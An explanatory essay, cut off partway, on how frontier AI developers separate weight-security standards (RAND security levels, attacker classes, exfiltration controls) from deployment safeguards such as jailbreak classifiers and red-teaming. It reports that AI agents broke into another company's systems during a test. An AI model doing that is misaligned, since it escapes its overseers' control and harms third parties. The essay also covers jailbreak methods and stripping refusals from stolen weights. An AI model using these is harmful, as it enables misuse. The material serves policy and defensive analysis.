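# Separate security and deployment standards for frontier AI models

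## Two routes to a dangerous capability: stealing the model and using the product

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish policies that tie their safeguards to how dangerous a model has become. Several of these policies set separate security and deployment standards. The security standard specifies how well the model itself must be protected against theft or tampering, and the deployment standard specifies how well the developer must guard against misuse by people who have access to the model, for instance through a chat product. The two standards address different attackers with different methods, and a developer can in principle make one strict and the other lax.

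### What a thief gets and a customer does not

Security standards mostly protect the files that hold a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and computers powerful enough to run them has the model. The developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers, which receive customers' requests and send back only the replies.

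Safeguards sit at several points along that path. Some are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that run around the model. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has an October 2024 design on its website with four layers. Access controls fit the safeguards to the type of user. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognize harmful material, scan requests and replies as they pass. Slower and more expensive classifiers check the replies afterwards. Staff look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, and patch the ones they find.

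A customer who wants help with a weapon has to get past all of these layers, and the developer can watch the attempts, close the account or retrain a classifier overnight. Someone who steals the weights avoids almost all of this, because the classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers. The copied model still has its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them by training it further on examples in which it complies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its case for protecting weights on this risk, since their release or unauthorized modification may permit "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

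A developer can patch its product the day it learns of a jailbreak, but it cannot patch or recall a stolen copy of the model. The same is true after an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone who downloads them has the same access a thief would.

Stealing the model is also difficult. A thief must break into a defended company, copy very large files out unnoticed, and find the hardware to run the model. An angry amateur might find a jailbreak by chance but is very unlikely to manage the theft. A foreign intelligence service could attempt either.

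Preventing theft of a model and preventing misuse of the product require different defenses. In the same October 2024 plans, Anthropic listed its intended security controls: more than one person to authorize access to the weights, a hardware key and a written justification for each request, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for surveillance equipment. These controls don't stop a paying customer from misusing the model with a clever prompt. A classifier that reads prompts can help with that, but it doesn't protect the weights from theft.

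### If the model can do X, then safeguards Y

No developer applies the strictest safeguards to every model, because most models could not do much harm. The frameworks therefore start from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to help someone down one of those paths.

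The developer therefore promises that if a model can do X, safeguards Y will be in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces an example from Anthropic's 2024 policy. In that example, X was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Y was stricter security and deployment safeguards, both aimed at attackers who do not work for a state.

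People who disagree about whether dangerous models are two years away or twenty can still agree on a conditional commitment about what should happen when one arrives. A developer pays for the safeguards only if the condition is met. For the commitment to work, the developer has to notice when that happens. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which are tests built around specific harmful scenarios. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the real ones so that a model does not cross a real threshold between two rounds of testing.

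Such tests are an imprecise way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can miss things. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, though the company thought the resulting risk was small. In February 2026 it acknowledged that it was increasingly hard to rule out confidently that its newest models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like.

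### Three frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the three frameworks that matter most here. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. Version 2.0, of October 2024, set separate security and deployment standards within numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite that introduced published safety roadmaps and reports quantifying the risk across all of the company's deployed models. Anthropic has since amended the policy further, reaching version 3.3 on May 26, 2026.

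Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, and version 3.1 followed on April 17, 2026. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Google divides its safeguards into "security mitigations" and "deployment mitigations." For each Critical Capability Level, the framework recommends a security level from a scale by the research organization RAND, which ranks protection by the strength of the attacker it should stop. The framework sets no fixed level for deployment but requires a review before release. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, that review includes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

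OpenAI (2023) published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a beta version on December 18, 2023. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, has two thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model at the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

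In August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. It was still applying the framework two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold, for hacking ability. By late September, it was also drafting rules for the safety documentation a training run should have before it continues, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

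### Risk before and after mitigation

OpenAI's 2023 draft contains the plainest early version of the reasoning for two tracks. OpenAI planned to grade each model twice as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. The "pre-mitigation" score would come from testing the model without safeguards, including copies specially trained for the misuse in question. The "post-mitigation" score would come from running the same tests with the safeguards on. For both scores, testers would look for the worst case they knew of.

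OpenAI used the two scores for different decisions. If a model scored high in any area before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its defenses against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

| Risk before mitigation | Risk after mitigation | Hardened security | Release | Further development |
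|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Not required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Medium | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | High | Required | Barred | Allowed |
| Critical | High | Required | Barred | Allowed |
| Critical | Critical | Required | Barred | Barred |

A model that scores high before mitigation and medium after it needs both scores. Suppose a model can give meaningful help in making a biological weapon to someone who has taken an introductory biology course, which was one of the draft's criteria for high. OpenAI adds refusals and filters, and in testing the public product now gives useful help only to people who are already experts. That counts as medium, so the product can go on sale. The weights on the server are still as dangerous as before, because a thief could run them without the filters and train away the refusals. OpenAI accordingly said the hardening was meant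 to keep its mitigations "from being circumvented via exfiltration" (smuggling data out).

If OpenAI had used only the score after mitigation, every improvement in its filters would have justified weaker security for the weights. Using only the score before mitigation would have prevented it from ever releasing a high-scoring model, however good the filters became. The draft used the term "containment measures" for steps that reduce the risks of possessing a model and "deployment mitigations" for steps that reduce the risks of using it.

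A thief does not inherit the mitigations, with one exception among OpenAI's examples, which is redacting dangerous material from the training data. A stolen model trained that way would still lack the knowledge unless someone taught it. By the draft's own logic, redaction should lower the score before mitigation, and with it the need for security, whereas a filter on the finished product should lower only the score after mitigation. OpenAI did not spell this out, and the phrase "without any mitigations in place" leaves it unclear how testers should have treated a model trained on redacted data.

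The two tracks also start at different times. Someone can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, months before any customer sees it, whereas product filters aren't needed until there is a product. OpenAI noted that hardening security takes a long time, so a forecast of high risk was enough to start that work. Google's current framework has the same asymmetry for misuse. Its condition on deployment safeguards applies only to release outside the company, while its security condition also applies to continued development of the model.

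### One trigger, two standards

By November 2024, the companies that had published detailed frameworks all treated security and deployment separately. METR compared the three policies then in force, those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found eight shared elements, with the security of model weights and deployment mitigations as two of them. Six months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks. Their joint text listed changes to a system's behavior and security for unreleased weights as separate examples of what a framework should include.

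Three documents are a small sample, and they were not independent. OpenAI's draft credited other organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", which is Anthropic's term. The documents' agreement shows that competitors found the distinction useful enough to adopt, but it is weak evidence that each company reached it on its own.

METR's comparison also shows that all three policies used the same capability thresholds for security and deployment safeguards. When a model came near a threshold, the developer was to strengthen both, as in Anthropic's rule on weapons. This approach is easy to state and easy for an outsider to check, but it can be wasteful. Stricter security slows a company's own researchers, and stricter filters turn away honest customers. For some capabilities, the people most likely to do harm may have no realistic way of stealing a model, or no need to. A developer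 could instead consider who would want each capability and how they would get it, then tighten only the standard that would hinder them.

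## What each standard is measured against

To tighten one standard without changing the other, a developer needs a way to measure each. RAND's scale measures security. Deployment has no equivalent, so a developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough for each dangerous capability.

### Five classes of thief

RAND published the security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale covers only the theft of weights. Weights take up terabytes and few people need to read them in full, so a company has a realistic chance of preventing their theft. A model's architecture, the design of its network, is harder to protect because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. Weights are also valuable to a thief because training a model costs far more than running it. Training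 GPT-4 took a reported $78 million of computing, while RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

RAND sorts thieves by what they can bring to a single operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
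| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Major criminal group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or a job at the company |
| OC4 | State agency on a routine operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
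| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

By definition, attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. RAND presents this as a simplification, since real attackers differ in money, skill, staff and existing access. OC3, for example, includes both a criminal syndicate and a disgruntled employee who has little money but can already log in. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defenses only partly overlap.

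RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. RAND generally placed the defense against a method in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight methods seemed out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company needs defenses against them only at the top two levels.

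### Five levels of protection

The levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and a company can mostly reach that level by using modern cloud services, multifactor authentication and limited permissions. At SL2, the company follows good practice thoroughly. It encrypts the weights, keeps them on servers rather than laptops, guards its data centers and brings in outside reviewers. This should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, who remain one of the biggest risks at that level.

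At SL3, defenders assume that the thief already has some access. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company runs a program to detect threats from its own employees.

SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by state agencies. These agencies know about many software flaws that nobody else does, so defenders build limits into hardware at the most critical points instead of relying on software. One such limit is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights.

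At SL5, RAND calls for all weights not used in production to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world and protected to a level equivalent to that for top secret information. It also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

A strong defense against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defense against another. A company that spends heavily on software security gains little if a spare copy of the weights sits on a poorly defended server, or if someone can bribe an engineer.

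Even a system that fully meets its level could still be breached. RAND asked its experts about the chance that a single operation would succeed, and noted that a target facing many operations is more likely to be breached. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed about 64 percent of the time. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though presumably against many different targets.

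### How realistic the top levels are

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Its researchers believed that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and a model that serves customers has to be online. They recommended developing hardware that could run a model while keeping its weights sealed inside, and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies.

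SL4 depends partly on confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted even while working on it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over some details of SL3. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A promise to reach SL2 is therefore fairly definite, but two experts could inspect the same company and disagree about whether it had reached SL4.

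Since then, several groups have started preparing for SL5. More than 50 people from AI companies, data center operators, chip makers and national security are working on a technical roadmap and standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, one of the task force's leaders set the goal of giving US companies the option of SL5 within three years.

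Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. They started with the requirements that take years to arrange, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. That suggests SL5 was still years away for any company that had not begun building.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the 2024 study, called for a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also warned that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources of their own. The OC scale measures attackers by people, months and dollars, so a lone criminal whose AI agents can do the work of ten hackers could be rated OC2 but perform like OC3.

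In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reused the classes unchanged in a parallel set of five levels for research secrets, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights.

At the upper levels, protecting a technique is harder on staff than protecting weights, because a researcher can give away a good idea in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expected levels 4 and 5 to involve restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A rival could still get around a strict security standard for weights by stealing the method and training its own model.

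### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's weapons threshold triggers AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines the ASL-3 Security Standard by listing potential thieves, much as RAND does. The company must be "highly protected" against most theft attempts by criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that use the same broad methods against all their targets.

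The standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by developing a new chain of exploits or recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and, since May 2025, insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Apart from the exclusion of those insiders, the attackers it covers resemble RAND's OC3, which puts the standard near SL3.

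Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it assumed its tests would show that the model adds little to their ability to do harm. A country with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that is useful mainly to undergraduates. This argument is reasonable if the state only uses the model itself, but it does not account for a state leaking the stolen weights or passing them to a group that would gain a great deal from them.

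To meet the standard, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria. First, it had to do threat modeling, which means working out who might attack, what they would want and how they would get to it. Second, it had to follow recognized security frameworks, with access controls, checks on purchased software and hardware, and constant monitoring. Third, it had to plan audits, including independent reviews and simulated attacks by experts. Fourth, it had to document that the protection holds when a partner runs the model on its own systems.

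The second criterion includes the standard's only staffing figure, an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of Anthropic's employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks. When Anthropic put the standard into effect in May 2025, the share was 5.2 percent, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Outsiders can easily understand this number, but it measures effort, and a company with a large security team can still leave a copy of the weights somewhere insecure.

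Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. Its two-person rule for access to the weights, part of the October 2024 plans, now had a time limit, so permission lapsed automatically. Company computers blocked programs not on an approved list. Changes to the most sensitive code needed extra review.

By Anthropic's account, its most unusual control was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are far larger than the text a model sends to customers, so a tight limit hinders a thief far more than a customer. At ten megabits per second, for example, one terabyte takes about nine days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief who had already broken in would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected.

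### Google's Security Level 2+

RAND's SL2 does little about insiders, and SL3 demands considerably more work. Google defines a step between them, "Security Level 2+", and recommends it for all of its misuse thresholds. The step starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
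- background checks on staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- a response team on call around the clock

Insiders and well-resourced criminals are the OC3 attackers that SL3 should stop. Google nevertheless treats SL3 as a further step, which may add controls to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone and to keep data from leaving. At SL2+, then, Google takes measures against OC3 attackers but doesn't promise that they will probably fail. Outsiders can't easily check how much protection those measures provide.

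Google adopts the goal of each RAND level but not its list of measures. This fits RAND's advice, since RAND intended the lists as information for security teams, not as rules. More significantly, Google can accept a lower level than it recommends if the model's protection matches what other developers give similar models, so its standard is measured partly against what its competitors do.

### The ASL-3 Deployment Standard

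The deployment standard, by contrast, required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question. Anthropic split this requirement into seven criteria and matched each one to measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection but could not rule it out.

| Criterion | What Anthropic must show | Main measures in May 2025 |
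|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | It has mapped the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the product | Consultations with biosecurity experts |
| Defense in depth | Several layers of safeguards, so that one catches what another misses | Classifiers, later monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Tests during research and before release |
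| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they make catastrophic harm much easier | Retraining of classifiers within days to weeks |
| Monitoring | It has named in advance the evidence that would show the risk is acceptable, and reviews it regularly | Scans of past conversations, and searches of forums and black markets for jailbreaks |
| Trusted users | It has rules for giving vetted users looser safeguards, with other controls to compensate | Exemptions from some blocks for verified organizations |
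| Third-party environments | The safeguards hold when a partner runs the model | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere |

Two of these, threat modeling and third-party environments, also appear in the Security Standard, but most of the others have no close counterpart there. For instance, a company does not loosen the security around its model weights for trusted users.

The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a pass-or-fail test, but its key words are matters of degree. Attackers must not be able to get dangerous information "consistently", and the information must not "greatly" increase what they could do with other available tools. Anthropic deliberately set no number of testing hours and no passing score, because the right threshold depends on how well it can spot jailbreaks and how fast it can fix them. A product with a new jailbreak every month that the company fixes within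 a day could be safer than one with a single jailbreak a year that nobody fixes.

The biosecurity experts also influenced what the safeguards try to stop. They thought a model would add to the risk mostly by answering many questions over a long period as someone worked through an error-prone process. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past the safeguards for one question after another, because a trick that works once is of little use to someone who needs help for months. It did not aim to block every dangerous fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, which is easy to find elsewhere.

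### How the classifiers work and how well they do

The main defense is a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. They can block a reply while Claude is still producing it. To build them, Anthropic wrote a document that sorts uses into three groups: prohibited, acceptable but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It then had a model generate example conversations for each group and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers learn from the middle group to tell a weapons question from a biology student's homework. At first they covered only biological weapons.

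When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic has a model write many variations of it and retrains a classifier on them. In its research, this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, that of unfamiliar ones.

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published test results in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. They paid people to spend an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype guarded by classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to most of the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to run, so the researchers built a more practical version. They tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model, of which 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary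 requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent.

The strongest result, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, came from a system that was too strict to sell, while the low refusal rate came from a different system that had mainly faced machine-written attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version online for a week and invited the public to break it. Four participants got past the safeguards on all eight test questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that its testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it said it knew how to fix.

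In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output classifier evaluated each reply on its own, so an attacker could disguise a dangerous answer with code words that made sense only to someone who had read the question. The new classifiers evaluate the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save compute, a lightweight classifier screens everything and sends only suspicious conversations to one that uses more compute. The system also uses linear probes, simple formulas that check for signs of danger in Claude's internal calculations. The probes add almost no computation because Claude has to do those calculations anyway.

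Together these changes cut the computation needed by a factor of 40 compared with having the more compute-intensive classifier read everything. The system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no red-teamer obtained answers to all eight test questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give.

That is good evidence against universal jailbreaks but weaker evidence against partial ones. An attacker who gets detailed answers to three of the eight questions fails the test, but may learn the three things they were missing.

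### Google's two ladders, and why one disappeared

Google at first tried to give deployment a scale like the one for security. Its 2024 framework had five security levels and four deployment levels. Google compared the security levels with those in an earlier draft of RAND's report.

| Level | Security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls | Safety training and filters against general misuse |
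| 1 | Few people can reach the raw weights of the most valuable models (about SL3) | Safeguards aimed at the specific dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2 | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the weights alone without special permission (SL3 to SL4) | Release only after red-teamers confirm that the safeguards meet a target set in advance |
| 3 | Those who can reach the weights alone must use hardened workstations (about SL4) | High confidence that nobody can use the capability at all |
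| 4 | Staff generally cannot reach the weights, even together (about SL5) | No such level |

Each security level makes it harder than the last for anyone, including staff, to access the model's weights. The deployment requirements change in kind from level to level. Level 1 narrows the target from general misuse at level 0 to one capability, level 2 adds proof that the safeguards work, and level 3 requires a result that Google called an open research problem.

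Google did not specify which security or deployment level a given capability would require. It left that to future versions and said the deployment options would need to be tailored to each use and risk.

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, made the assignments for security only. It replaced Google's own security levels with RAND's, and replaced the deployment levels with a safety-case review before release, which the current framework still requires. The developer also has to update the safety case after release as it learns more.

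Google explained the change in a footnote. The procedure came from the old Deployment Level 2, and Google thought it "extends naturally" to the risks that had called for Level 3 and was worth applying at every threshold. If a capability is so dangerous that nobody should have access to it, the safety case has to show that nobody can get access. Because the procedure's requirements already vary with the capability, separate levels add nothing. In the main text, Google said that deployment safeguards are more iterative than security and depend more on the capability.

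By version 3.1, the review also covered factors other than the quality of the safeguards: how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether another company's public model already offers the same capability with weaker protection. A filter that is good enough for a small private trial could therefore be inadequate for a worldwide launch.

### Why thieves fit on a scale and customers do not

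Security standards aim to prevent one event, the loss of a model's weights. A company can rank its defenses by the strongest attacker they would stop. Each RAND attacker class includes the abilities of the classes below it, so defenses that stop a state agency also stop a hobbyist. The ranking doesn't depend on what the model can do, because defenses that would keep a spy agency away from a model good at biology would also protect one good at hacking. The model's capabilities matter only when the company decides how strong its defenses need to be.

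Deployment safeguards are specific to a capability. A classifier that recognizes questions about growing dangerous viruses won't catch questions about breaking into power stations. The safeguards also have to let honest customers through, and for some capabilities their requests look much like the dangerous ones. A company can't simply make the safeguards stricter, the way it can add another lock to improve security, because they would start refusing biologists or security engineers.

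How much a model adds to the harm an attacker can do depends on what the attacker lacks, which RAND's classes do not measure. A novice may gain a great deal from the model, while a state weapons program may barely need it. Ranking customers by strength would therefore not help much, because the strongest attackers are often not the most worrying.

A possible substitute is the effort needed to break the safeguards. The results for the classifiers already include a number of expert hours, and a developer could promise that its product would withstand 1,000 or 10,000 hours of attack. This measure would make sense for theft, since the first success can't be undone. But how much a jailbreak matters depends on how far it spreads and how long it lasts. An expert can post the text of a jailbreak on a forum, and a novice can then use it with no effort until the developer finds and fixes the hole.

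## From one safety level per model to two separate standards

Anthropic's first policy already distinguished security from deployment, but the requirements for both increased with each AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic modeled these levels loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. A level was formally a set of safety measures, but Anthropic also used the level numbers to describe models. An "ASL-3 model" was one dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 measures, and it needed all of them.

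### The 2023 package

Version 1.0 had two lists of measures for each level. Anthropic had to have the "containment measures" in place before it could store a model's weights, and the "deployment measures" before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. A chess program was at ASL-1 and needed neither. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2.

A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially increasing the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe or by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. To test for these signs, Anthropic drew up five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that would spread across badly protected computers, and another was to add a feature to a web programming tool. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least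 one of ten attempts, and it met the threshold by passing at least half of the tasks.

Either route triggered all the ASL-3 requirements. If a model did well on the programming tasks but knew nothing useful about weapons, Anthropic would still have had to harden its security against criminals and terrorists, and have world-class experts attack the product for many dozens of hours on each misuse topic. It would also have had to scan customers' and employees' use for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and keep records of that use for at least 30 days. Yet Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Many of these measures would have guarded against a danger that the test had not found.

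### Safeguards attached to thresholds

In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic stopped assigning ASLs to models and used them only for groups of safeguards. For each capability threshold, it listed the standards it had to meet under "Required Safeguards". Anthropic separated the two tracks with the clause "it may not be necessary to upgrade both the Deployment and Security Standards".

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the change as part of proportional protection, the principle that safeguards grow with the risk. The more specific reason in the policy's changelog is that the company wanted to match safeguards to particular capabilities instead of broad categories of model. Anthropic also stopped treating the programming tasks as a trigger because it no longer believed that abilities at that level called for ASL-3 protection.

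By version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025, Anthropic had four thresholds. The required standards varied by threshold, and for two of the thresholds the security standard differed from the deployment standard.

| Ability the model has reached | Security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Substantial help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
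| Fully automating the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 | No increase |
| Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | No increase |

For the two abilities related to AI research, Anthropic also planned to write an "affirmative case", an evidence-backed argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had not yet set a threshold for hacking, but listed it as a capability to investigate. It left open whether a model that was good at hacking would need stricter security, stricter deployment safeguards or neither.

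### What a pair of levels can express

With four levels, a single safety level per model allows four settings, while separate security and deployment levels allow sixteen. Most of the extra settings may never be useful, but the table already contains two of them.

The difference grows when a model crosses several thresholds. The company then needs the highest security level that any of those thresholds requires and, separately, the highest deployment level. Under version 2.2, a model that can help novices make weapons and can also dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security because of its research ability, and ASL-3 deployment safeguards because of its knowledge of weapons. If Anthropic had to choose one level for both, ASL-3 would leave the weights underprotected, while ASL-4 would add a deployment standard that Anthropic had not yet written, for a danger the model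 did not pose.

Using two standards also removes the assumption that all models can be ranked from least to most dangerous. One model might need ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment safeguards while another needs the reverse, and neither would rank above the other. A company would mainly need to protect its servers for the first model, but could release the second safely only with good filters.

Anthropic used this freedom in only one direction. Two of its thresholds raised security alone, but none raised deployment safeguards alone.

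### Different gates for training and release

Even in 2023, containment measures determined whether Anthropic could start or continue training a model, and deployment measures determined whether it could let people use the model. Anthropic stated in a footnote to version 2.2 that meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard was enough to continue training, whether or not the company had met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

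Under the rule, if Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security but did not yet have it, the company would keep comparing that model's abilities with those of the next model during training. If the new model caught up, Anthropic would pause training until the security was in place. It compared the models by effective compute, an estimate that combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in training methods. Unfinished filters would not cause a pause, but Anthropic could not release the model without them or an adequate substitute.

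Requiring security during training but deployment safeguards only at release makes sense if the danger comes from outsiders, who can steal an unreleased model but cannot jailbreak it. It also gives a company the months of training to build its filters.

Separating the two standards works less well if the danger comes from employees or from the model itself. Anthropic therefore defined its deployment standards to cover internal users as well as customers, although in version 2.0 it replaced intensive red-teaming for internal use with access controls and monitoring. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for outside release, and considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, however, it also applies the deployment requirement to high-risk uses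 inside the company.

As a result, weak security restricts a company more than weak filters do. A company with strong security and poor filters can keep training a dangerous model and delay its release. Under Anthropic's rules, a company with excellent filters and poor security could neither train nor release the model, because it was not allowed to store the weights.

### Starting early on one track

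OpenAI had planned to start security work early based on a forecast, while Anthropic used a test. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using the programming tasks as a trigger but kept them as a "checkpoint". It aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to it, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It set no such goal for deployment. It also promised to publish an update on its progress and to start testing for the full threshold on AI research.

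A checkpoint of this kind is a modest precaution. Programming ability is easier to measure than the ability to automate a researcher's whole job, and it should appear earlier. If the more dangerous ability arrived sooner than expected, Anthropic would already have most of the required security.

But the change also weakened the policy. In 2023, if a model passed the programming tests, Anthropic would have had to put both the ASL-3 security and deployment measures in place. A year later, a similar result created only a goal for security, and Anthropic could be merely "close" to meeting it. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for dropping the deployment requirement, which was never a good match for the ability, but that argument does not explain why security went from a requirement to a goal.

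### Different remedies when safeguards fall short

Inadequate deployment safeguards, such as filters, and inadequate security create different emergencies. Anthropic planned separate responses to them, each including a temporary fix and a last resort.

The temporary fixes for deployment included blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for questions in the dangerous field, and making automatic monitoring more sensitive. When several options were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until the filters were good enough.

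For security, the temporary fix was to move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else, and the last resort was to delete them.

Withdrawing a model is embarrassing and costs revenue, but the company can reverse it. Deleting the weights destroys what a very expensive training run produced. Outsiders should probably trust the promise to delete less, since executives would have a strong incentive to decide that keeping the weights on an isolated network was enough. Anthropic itself expected that it would rarely need either last resort. Deletion also doesn't help if a thief has already copied the weights.

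Anthropic's 2023 policy was less definite. If a model passed a level's threshold during training, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than tests had indicated, the company would stop adding customers and check whether existing uses posed an emergency.

### May 2025: both standards at once

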